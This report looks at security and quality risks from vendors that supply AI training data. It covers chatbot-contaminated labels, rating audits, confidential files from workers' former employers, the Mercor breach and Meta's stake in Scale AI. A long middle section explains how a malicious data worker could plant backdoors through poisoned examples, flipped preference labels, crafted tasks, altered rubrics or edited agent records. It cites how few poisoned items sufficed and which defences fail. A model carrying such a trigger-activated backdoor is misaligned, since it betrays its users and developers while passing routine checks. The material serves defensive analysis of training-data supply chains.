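The developer most at risk is probably one whose own chatbot the labellers use. If labellers on an OpenAI project paste in ChatGPT's answers, and the model being trained shares a base model with that version of ChatGPT, the new model could inherit habits that OpenAI was trying to remove. Answers from a rival's chatbot would be much less likely to have this effect. The experiments used only the output of a teacher model with one strong preference, whereas a vendor's batch would mix human writing with text from several chatbots. Nobody has shown that a trait has reached a commercial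 model in this way.

### Majority votes

Vendors can reduce mistakes by giving the same task to several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose three raters each choose the better of two answers, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The vote is therefore right 97.2% of the time. If all three raters instead paste in the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time, they always agree. The vote is then right only 90% of the time, and the vendor gains no accuracy by paying three people instead of one. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 tasks, including a case where only two raters use the chatbot.

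| Raters | Majority right | All three agree | All three agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three work independently | 972 | 730 | 1 |
| Two use the same chatbot, one works alone | 900 | 820 | 10 |
| All three use the same chatbot | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

If two of the three raters use the same chatbot, the vote no longer helps, because they outvote the honest rater every time the chatbot is wrong. The vendor may even think that quality has improved, because the raters disagree less. Independent raters disagree on 270 tasks, which include almost all the tasks where the majority is wrong, and a reviewer can check them. When all three raters use the chatbot, there are no disagreements to check, and the developer receives 100 wrong labels that were unanimous.

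One person with three accounts causes the same problem, as does a confusing guideline that three honest people misread in the same way. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to collect a language model's answers to the task and credit workers only for information those answers don't contain. This should penalise workers who paste in a chatbot's answers, although it probably works best when the vendor can guess which chatbot they used.

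### Known answers and audits

Vendors can also mix in test questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a worker must get at least eight out of ten of these right. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. A worker who takes the same care on half the tasks and guesses between two options on the rest is right 70% of the time and passes only 38% of the time. The check is therefore fairly good at finding guessers, though it also fails 7% of careful workers.

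Test questions with known answers don't reliably catch workers who use chatbots. A worker who pastes in answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time passes the test 93% of the time. The vendor could choose questions that chatbots get wrong, but it would have to replace them with each new generation of models, and workers can share the answers with each other. Many tasks, such as judging the tone of a letter, have no single right answer to test against.

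In an audit, a reviewer checks a sample of finished work. This quickly exposes someone who submits gibberish, but it can miss rarer faults. If 1% of labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the errors. Reviewers who are data workers themselves face the same deadlines as the people they check, and may check an answer with the same chatbot that was used to write it.

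Reviewers also vary in how well they recognise chatbot text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often write with chatbots are good at spotting it, although earlier research had found annotators unreliable on average. Speed is a poor clue. Of the researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed chatbot use, 64% cited unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected chatbot users took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that chatbot users finish early.

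### Material from former employers

A worker can also submit excellent data they had no right to supply. Developers want models that can do office work, and companies keep the best examples of it in private files. In October 2025, Mercor's chief executive said that AI developers were turning to companies' former senior employees for their knowledge instead of signing expensive data contracts with the companies (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*). Former employees can generally sell their knowledge, but not their old employer's files.

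Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake asked contractors for files from past and current jobs, along with the original request for each piece of work. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, and offered them a tool called Superstar Scrubbing to help. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 warn that this relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential, and contractors who want the payment may not judge that well.

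Mercor has also tried to buy people's past work through LinkedIn, according to Wall Street Journal extracts in Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*. The people it approached said they did not own the rights. Handshake's co-founder Garrett Lord advertised on LinkedIn for codebases and internal databases and wrote "We anonymize everything."

On 21 April 2026, the law firm Hausfeld filed *Ananthula v. Mercor.io*, one of the lawsuits that followed the Mercor breach, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. One plaintiff, Thitipun Srinarmwong, alleges that Mercor's project managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their firms as long as they hid or slightly changed the source. When Srinarmwong wrote in a way that protected confidential information, reviewers allegedly criticised the work as too short and vague. Another plaintiff, David Bevvino-Berv, who once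 worked at Goldman Sachs, says he saw financial models that he suspected came from other companies.

Mercor disputes these claims. Bevvino-Berv's suspicion is weak evidence by itself, since a skilled banker can invent a realistic model. Srinarmwong's account is more specific, and messages from the reviewers could confirm or refute it. Reviewers could also plausibly cause this without meaning to, because if they keep rejecting vague work, the easiest way for a worker to add convincing detail is to open an old file.

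The developer may then hold data it has no right to use. Employers generally own the documents their staff write at work, so neither a former employee nor a vendor that buys the documents from that employee can sell the rights to them. Removing a bank's name from a financial model leaves the bank's formulas in place. If the vendor promised in its contract that the data was lawful, the developer could perhaps recover its losses from the vendor, but that promise doesn't bind the bank.

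If the bank sued over trade secrets, a developer that had asked for real files from past jobs would find it harder to claim ignorance. US copyright law doesn't require proof that an infringer knew it was infringing, though the developer might argue that training was fair use. If the developer lost, it could easily delete the file, but it might have to retrain the model to remove what the model had learned from it.

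## Could a malicious data worker plant hidden behaviour in a model?

A malicious data worker probably could plant hidden behaviour in a model, but this is much easier with some kinds of data than others. In one experiment, 50 to 90 false example answers were enough. False preference labels seem to be less effective. In the best-known test, about 5% of all preference labels had to be false before the behaviour appeared in the finished model, which is a larger share than one worker would normally supply on a large project. Later training on clean data often weakens the behaviour but may not remove it.

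Data poisoning means placing false or crafted examples in training data to change what a model does. Unlike an ordinary cheat, the attacker cares what the model learns. The attacker's labels all push the model in the same direction, whereas careless mistakes vary and partly cancel out.

### What an attacker might control and want

The attacker may want a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For example, a model might refuse to help with a crime unless the request includes the trigger. After the model's release, the attacker could use the phrase or sell it to others. Other goals need no trigger. A company might want the model to praise its products, and a saboteur might want it to give longer answers, which cost customers more because developers usually charge by length.

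How much a worker controls depends on the job. Some workers just choose between two answers, so they can falsify only the label. Others also write the prompt, which lets them include a trigger. A worker who writes example answers controls the whole example. People who write rubrics or build simulated workplaces can affect the reward for many attempts at once. Anyone who can edit the vendor's stored data can also change other people's work.

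### From a false label to the finished model

In the warfarin example, suppose honest physicians prefer the safer answer 90% of the time. Under the formula for preference data, the reward model scores the safer answer ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points higher. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, the safer answer wins 86% of the comparisons and its lead falls to 1.8 points, so the reward model still scores it clearly higher.

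A malicious data worker can plant hidden behaviour by using a trigger, such as an odd phrase, that honest workers don't use. If the worker adds the phrase to some prompts and always picks the worse answer, every label on prompts with that phrase is false, and there are no honest labels to offset them. A few hundred such labels can therefore reverse the reward model's scores on prompts with the phrase while barely changing its other scores.

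The developer then has the main model write its own answers, which the reward model scores. The attacker's influence can fade at this stage. If the developer uses new prompts without the trigger, the main model isn't trained to respond to it. If the main model almost never writes a harmful answer, the reward model rarely has one to reward. Developers also usually penalise the main model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much any reward can change it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that this makes the effect of a false preference harder to predict than that of a false numerical reward.

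Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The effect can fade here too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons. Two small models gave a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer in under 7% of cases before training and about 99% afterwards. But they produced the attacker's kind of answer to new prompts much less reliably. One possible explanation is that DPO only trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, so an answer can become a hundred times more likely than its rival while the model still almost never writes it.

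### Experiments with false preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an attacker who writes prompts and labels the answers. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which workers had written harmful requests and picked the less harmful of two replies. They added a trigger word to some of the requests and swapped the labels on those comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters then gave the safer reply the higher score.

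| Comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

After training on data that included only 212 false comparisons, the reward model preferred the more harmful reply to most requests containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

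The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each on 224 requests with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared in both sizes when 5% of the comparisons were false, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. 3% was enough if they trained the chatbot on the prompts twice, or if all the false comparisons concerned murder. When they all concerned murder, the backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

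These figures depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer made no quality checks, used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot, and had a single worker write each prompt and judge the replies. Even so, they thought the 5% requirement might make the attack impractical.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who can only flip labels and wants to make the model's answers longer without making them noticeably less safe. After the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned one to 73% of prompts. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words), and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

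However, the researchers chose which labels to flip by analysing the whole dataset, which an ordinary data worker never sees. When they instead flipped labels at random among the pairs where the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers to only 57% of prompts, and 13.7% of its answers were harmful. A lone worker would probably get results closer to these, while a vendor's engineer with access to the stored data could do better.

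In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add whole comparisons, including the written answers. They tried to make a model praise or criticise six subjects, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tested each of these 12 goals on two datasets. They added 2,000 comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the planted ones. Then, in each of three rounds, they had the model generate 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest.

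The attack worked in 18 of the 24 combinations, where "worked" means that at least 10% of the model's top answers expressed the attacker's view by the end and the share was rising. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases where the attacker wanted praise, the model included it in at least 95% of its top answers. A developer would quickly notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in reply to a question about tax, so behaviour this frequent would not stay hidden. An attacker would want a weaker or more selective effect, which the experiment did not test.

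### A fixed number of examples

An attacker may need roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

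One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A plausible reason the number didn't have to grow with model size is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents.

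Those documents stood in for text from the public web, which data workers do not supply. The team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to vendors. In one, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for this to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They found a similar pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger.

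Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and earlier studies found it harder to plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's safety training. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive the full post-training of a commercial model. When they trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted might not include the right ones.

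### Poison in two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked backdoors through successive training stages in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Later training on unpoisoned preference data reduced the compliance rate to almost zero.

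Training on clean data had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and then 1% of the comparisons used for DPO (about 425). The model complied with every request containing the trigger. Poisoning only the refusals had no effect, even at 4%, while poisoning only the comparisons gave a success rate of 92.8% at 1.5%. An attacker with access to both datasets therefore got a better result with fewer false items.

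Training with a separate reward model was more resistant. Flipping 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect unless the earlier examples were also poisoned, and the smallest model resisted even the combination. This casts some doubt on Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure, because their chatbots had also been trained to imitate poisoned examples before the reward model was involved. Rando and Tramèr say the attack works without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that the step may have helped a good deal.

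Poisoned example answers and poisoned comparisons reinforced each other only when they used the same trigger. The main danger is therefore a coordinated group, or one person with access to both kinds of data. A developer that buys both from the same vendor makes that access easier to get.

### Tasks, rubrics and simulated workplaces

A developer can avoid false preferences by training on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems, but someone still has to write the tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 crafted tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones without changing the checking software. After training on the mathematics set, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 75.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 10.7% for a model trained only on the ordinary tasks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached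 64.3%, compared with 11.2%. The models' mathematics scores hardly changed. The crafted tasks would look strange to anyone who read them, so the attack relies on nobody checking them before training.

Rubrics would give an attacker more influence per item, because one change affects every answer an AI judge scores with them. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) examines AI judges that compare answers using written criteria. The researchers revised the criteria so that a judge's preferences shifted on certain kinds of prompts but its results on a standard benchmark held up. They then trained other models on the judge's choices. Scale AI's publicly editable files show that an attacker might not need a job at the vendor to change the criteria.

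Agents give attackers another route, because their training data includes records of actions as well as text. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a shopping agent that normally clicks on the product a user wants, but sends out private data when a trigger appears. An attacker can plant this behaviour by editing the records of an agent's work, or by tampering with the websites or tools the agent uses while the developer collects those records. A worker who helps build a simulated office for a vendor might be able to do something similar. A backdoor in an agent could also do more damage than one in a chatbot, since the agent may have access to a company's email and files.

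### How much one worker could supply

Suppose a data worker rates 150 comparisons a week, spending about 15 minutes on each. The table shows how long that worker would need to supply the false items in each experiment.

| Experiment | False items | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 212 comparisons | 1.4 |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | 2,100 comparisons (5% of 42,000) | 14 |
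| Baumgärtner and colleagues, smaller dataset | 2,000 comparisons with written answers | 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16,500 labels (5% of 330,000) | 110 |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 250 documents | 1.7 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 examples | Less than 1 |

These times are too short for written material. An expert who writes ten example answers a week would need five to nine weeks to produce 50 to 90.

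For comparisons, a lone worker's main problem is that the project may end before they have supplied enough of them. At 15 minutes per comparison, a vendor that wants 42,000 within a week needs 280 workers, each supplying less than 0.4% of the data. Reaching 5% would take 14 colluding workers. One person with 14 rented accounts might also manage it, because someone who isn't really judging the answers could spend one minute on each comparison and finish 2,100 in 35 hours.

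Larger projects are safer only if the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. Poisoning 5% of a million comparisons would mean 50,000 comparisons, which would take one person more than six years. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, a larger project is no safer. The evidence for a fixed number comes from training from scratch and supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates the poisoned text directly.

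For preference data, it is less clear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of poisoning 5% of the data from the effect of poisoning 2,100 examples. They found that two training passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total, which suggests that the share matters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a mathematical proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a large number of them.

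Small sets of expert answers may therefore be the most exposed. The *s1* experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples. If a vendor hired 20 experts to write such a set, each would write 50, the bottom of the range that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Defences and their gaps

A vendor can limit how much data it accepts from each worker. If each worker could supply at most 0.5% of the 42,000 comparisons, or 210, an attacker who needed 5% would have to control ten accounts. The limit is much weaker against attacks that need a fixed number of examples, since two accounts could supply 250. It also doesn't stop an employee with access to the stored data from editing it.

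Giving each comparison to several workers is more effective. Suppose 5% of the workers are colluding, and the vendor assigns three workers to each comparison at random and takes the majority label. The attackers win only if they hold at least two of the three places:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

They would then control about 300 of the 42,000 labels, or roughly 0.7% instead of 5%. That is far fewer than the 2,100 needed to affect the finished chatbot, but more than the 212 that corrupted the reward model. The honest labels also help by giving the reward model examples in which the trigger makes no difference.

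This defence triples the labelling cost, and it suits comparisons better than written answers. A vendor would normally have a reviewer read each written answer. The reviewer would easily spot instructions for a crime where there should be a refusal, but might see nothing wrong with a friendly mention of a soft drink.

Outlier detection looks for labels or workers that don't fit the general pattern. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that the reward model found hardest to fit and trained again. The poisoned model still gave longer answers to 65% of prompts, down from 73%, and its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%, presumably because the filter also removed honest examples that taught the model to be safe. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their false answers were too similar to the real ones for outlier detection to work well.

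Checks on individual workers can at least make an attack slower. A worker who falsifies every label will soon stand out for disagreeing with colleagues. One who falsifies one label in ten is harder to distinguish from someone with unusual opinions. However, planting 2,100 false labels at that rate would require 21,000 comparisons, which would take 140 weeks at 150 comparisons a week.

Tests of the finished model should catch behaviour that needs no trigger, such as constant praise for one company. Backdoors are much harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger, and a near guess usually isn't enough. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the trigger on one poisoned Llama model, it behaved normally 93% of the time. Some tools try to reconstruct a trigger or look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, but Souly and colleagues describe this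 as a difficult, unsolved problem.

Further training on clean data can suppress a backdoor even if nobody has found it. This worked well in several of these experiments, but Sanderson and colleagues' results show that a little more poisoned data can revive the behaviour later. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with Anthropic's Claude models in which backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in the larger models.

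Developers can also buy example answers and comparisons from different vendors. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model rarely chose the attacker's answers unless the main model was already writing them most of the time. This defence works less well if the same people sign up with both vendors.

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the false examples before the developer inspects the data and the model. Recovery is also easier if the vendor records which account supplied each item, since a developer that finds one false example can then remove everything from that account and retrain. Both advantages depend on the developer having some reason to look for poisoning.

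### Real cases

No case of a data worker planting a backdoor in a commercial model seems to be public. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but describe the feasibility of this as "less well studied". The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because a working backdoor is not visible in ordinary use and a developer that found one might not announce it.

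A data worker would earn nothing from a backdoor unless they could find a buyer. A government or a criminal group would have a clearer motive and could pay for many accounts. Hackers who broke into a vendor's storage and could change the labels there might not need workers. The intruder at Mercor is known to have downloaded data, but there is no public evidence that they altered any.

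## What do AI developers do when a vendor becomes a risk?

AI developers either keep working with the vendor while they investigate, or reduce or stop the work they send it. After the Mercor breach, OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor, while Meta paused all of its own. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, several of Meta's competitors moved to leave Scale, although it had not been breached. Stopping work limits what a thief or competitor can learn from then on, but it doesn't recover anything that has already leaked.

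### The range of responses

The table sets out five responses, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on while investigating | Nothing by itself | New prompts and guidelines keep reaching a vendor that may still have an intruder |
| Restrict access | The most sensitive work, such as tasks that show an unreleased model | Ordinary projects continue, and the vendor keeps its old files |
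| Pause | All new material | The vendor keeps its old files, and its staff expect to return to the work |
| Wind down | New projects at once, and current ones as they finish | Weeks or months of further exposure |
| Terminate | All work, permanently | Copies that the vendor overlooks or fails to delete |

Terminating a contract doesn't recover guidelines that thieves have already copied, so the security case for a pause depends on what could still leak. Stopping work protects little if the intruder has gone and the vendor has fixed the weakness. In the first few days, though, the client usually can't tell whether either is true, and it can easily resume work if it learns that both are.

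A pause also gives the client some bargaining power. A vendor that wants the work back has a reason to answer questions quickly and accept an outside audit. The client loses most of this power if it terminates the contract, because the vendor then has little to gain by cooperating beyond its legal duties.

Restricting a vendor's access is a compromise. The client might move a project onto its own labelling tool, so that the vendor no longer stores the prompts and answers, or withhold tasks that involve an unreleased model, but workers can still photograph their screens. Winding down the contract suits a problem that is serious but not urgent, because the client can finish half-complete datasets and move the remaining work to other vendors.

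### Practical steps

The developer's most urgent step is to cancel the vendor's access. A vendor's staff may have accounts on the developer's labelling tool, and its software may hold keys for sending prompts to an unreleased model. The developer should cancel every key the thieves could have reached, without waiting for proof that they took it. It should also save the access logs, which show how each key has been used. If the vendor still needs access, the developer can issue new keys, but only once the vendor has cleaned the machines that will store them. Otherwise, malware like the kind hidden in LiteLLM would collect the new keys too.

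The developer then has to work out what the intruder could have seen. It needs a list of its projects at the vendor, showing where the vendor stored each one and which accounts could open it, to compare with the vendor's logs of the intruder's movements. The developer may learn from the logs that the intruder downloaded some files and could not have reached others. Often there are also many files that the intruder could have opened, but no record of whether they did. A cautious developer treats those files as leaked. It then has to pay experts to write new questions for a private test, but can do little about a list of planned projects except assume that competitors may know about it.

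The developer also has to check whether anyone altered the data, and delivery dates can help. The intruder had access to Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, so they could not have changed a client's own copy of a batch that arrived on 20 March. But a batch that arrived on 2 April might have been in Mercor's storage during those days.

Fingerprints make this check much easier. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the vendor records a fingerprint when a reviewer approves each batch, and keeps it somewhere the intruder can't reach, the developer can compute the fingerprint again on delivery and compare the two to see whether the batch has changed. The comparison doesn't catch a false answer that a data worker wrote before the reviewer approved it.

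Without fingerprints, the developer can have experts recheck a sample, which is slower and less reliable. Suppose an intruder replaced 50 of 10,000 example answers, about the smallest number that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A random sample of 300 would include at least one replaced answer 78% of the time, and the expert would still have to notice the problem. The developer should also compare the vendor's guidelines and rubrics with its own originals, in case the intruder changed those instead.

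Finally, if the contract allows it, the developer can require the vendor to return or delete the developer's files. The vendor usually certifies in writing that it has done so, but it may overlook backups, copies held by another company that supplied workers, or screenshots from monitoring software. Lawsuits can also prevent deletion, since a company generally has to keep documents that might be evidence. Mercor faces several suits over the breach, so it may have to restrict access to some files instead of deleting them.

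### Clients' choices after the Mercor breach

Meta paused all its work with Mercor within days after Mercor confirmed the breach, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The news came from Wired, which cited unnamed sources and described the pause as indefinite. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reports that a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal about three weeks later and said the company was investigating.

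OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The article also reports that other major AI developers were re-evaluating their work with Mercor.

Anthropic's response is less clear. The company declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. An article in The Next Web says both that Anthropic was investigating and that it had not commented on its exposure. The same article describes Google as "understood to be assessing" the breach.

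OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) were still Mercor customers in July 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, named OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. The Information reported that Mercor had listed all three among its top customers when talking to potential investors. The three developers may have changed how they work with Mercor without announcing it, for example by moving projects onto their own platforms or withholding the most sensitive ones.

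Meta does not appear to have resumed work with Mercor. It was missing from the list that Mercor gave investors, though the list covered only top customers and may have been incomplete. Later that month, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reported that the work had not restarted. This is weak evidence because the article attributes this claim to Wired, which broke the news of the pause in April.

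Mercor's November announcements don't show whether Meta resumed work with the company either. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's post about its latest funding, mentions neither Meta nor the breach. On the same day, Foody wrote on social media that Mercor had spent two years building tests and training data for "every frontier lab", according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Those two years include the months before the breach, so the claim could be true even if Meta never resumed work. As of early December 2026, neither company has publicly announced that the work has resumed, and after eight months the pause differs little in practice from a termination.

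### The voice-assistant reviews of 2019

Apple and Google paused similar work in 2019 and restarted it within months. Their contractors listened to short voice assistant recordings to check whether the software had understood them. In July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, including some made by accident. Later that month, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex in Siri recordings.

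Google stopped its reviews after the leak and promised a German regulator that it would not resume them in the European Union for at least three months. Apple suspended its programme worldwide in early August. The suspensions could not retrieve the recordings that VRT already had, and contractors still knew what they had heard.

Apple resumed listening to recordings in late October, after a software update that asked users whether they wanted to share them. It allowed only its own employees, not outside contractors, to listen. Google announced in September that it would review recordings only from users who had agreed again after a clearer explanation, and would filter out more accidental recordings.

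These pauses were easier to end than Meta's because the main complaint was that users had not knowingly agreed to let strangers listen, which the companies could fix by asking for consent. Mercor may have exposed Meta's secrets, and no single change at Mercor would show that the company is now safe. Apple's decision to use its own staff is still a useful model, since it kept the work going without the vendor.

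### The departures from Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's AI. Scale's other large customers, which competed with Meta, reacted within days.

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave after Scale's deal with Meta, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), which cites five people familiar with the matter. It talked to several of Scale's competitors that same week. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Two of the sources said the structure of data-labelling contracts would allow a quick exit. Google had also been looking for additional vendors for more than a year, so the deal seems to have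 sped up a gradual change. Google declined to comment.

OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale, but gave a different reason. A spokesperson said the company had begun winding down the work before the Meta deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the work would continue, saying "We don't want to ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen."

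The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, although a company winding down its work with a vendor does keep buying from it for a while. The spokesperson's account has some support, since Metz notes that Forbes had already reported a months-long wind-down, and sources told Reuters the same. The Meta deal may have hastened OpenAI's exit, but it probably didn't cause it.

Reuters reported that Microsoft was also backing away from Scale and that xAI was looking to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond. Later in June, Scale was found to have left clients' files open to the public, which gave all of these companies another reason to leave.

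Scale disputes that it lost its customers. Its chief financial officer said in November 2025 that the company was "still in business with all our customers" and worked with all the major AI developers, according to Newsio (2025). This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's confirmation that it was leaving. The officer may have meant only companies that still had contracts, or counted customers whose orders had shrunk to almost nothing. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*, published in December 2026, reports that several longtime customers, including competitors of Meta, stopped working with Scale after the deal, and that Scale has just cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers.

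### Ownership by a competitor

A competitor that owns part of a vendor may learn a client's secrets without breaking into anything, because the vendor's managers already know them. All five people who spoke to Reuters described a worry that Meta could learn its competitors' research priorities and plans.

Employees can take some of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Wang had run Scale while it worked for OpenAI and Google, and other employees were expected to follow him to Meta. They could honour their confidentiality agreements and still remember which methods had failed at another developer, which might save Meta from trying them. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to move, but a few senior managers could know more than hundreds of junior staff.

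Owners also receive information about the business. Even a summary of sales by customer could show an owner that a competitor had doubled its spending on medical data. Axios reports that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which limits Meta's power to give Scale orders but doesn't prevent Scale's leaders from sharing information with Meta. A press release from Scale AI (2026) names Wang as chairman of Scale's board in July 2026, 13 months after the announcement that he was leaving for Meta. Scale could keep customers' details out of the papers its chairman sees, but customers would have to trust it to do so.

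In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, a post on Scale's website, Lennon and Levinson (2025) state that Scale remains independent and will not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Droege, who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, wrote that "nothing has changed about our commitment to protecting customer data". He later said that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get "no preferential access", according to the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up's independence after Meta deal*.

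These promises work well for files and computer systems, where Scale can set permissions and log access, but they can do much less about what people remember. A client would also struggle to find out if Scale broke them. A break-in may leave evidence such as malware, a ransom demand or stolen files for sale, but if a former Scale manager mentions a competitor's plans in a meeting at Meta, the competitor has nothing to detect. Nobody has shown that Meta obtained a competitor's secrets through Scale, but the clients had to decide whether to accept a risk they couldn't monitor.

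Smaller stakes probably matter less. Nvidia, which trains AI models and makes chips, invested in Mercor in November 2026, according to Foody. The whole $750 million round, which had more than a dozen named investors, came to less than 4% of Mercor's $20 billion valuation. No client seems to have objected publicly.

### Why the companies chose differently

The developers have said little about their reasons, so most explanations of their choices are inferences. The kind of exposure probably explains much of the difference between the Mercor and Scale cases. Leaving Mercor would not undo the theft, but Meta's stake in Scale is lasting, so every new project there would create a new risk. Google's behaviour fits this explanation, because it reportedly planned to leave Scale over the stake but was still one of Mercor's top customers three months after the breach.

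Mercor's clients may also have made different decisions about whether to keep working with it because some had more material on its systems than others. If Meta had stored more there than OpenAI had, it would have had more to lose by continuing. No public evidence shows what each client stored.

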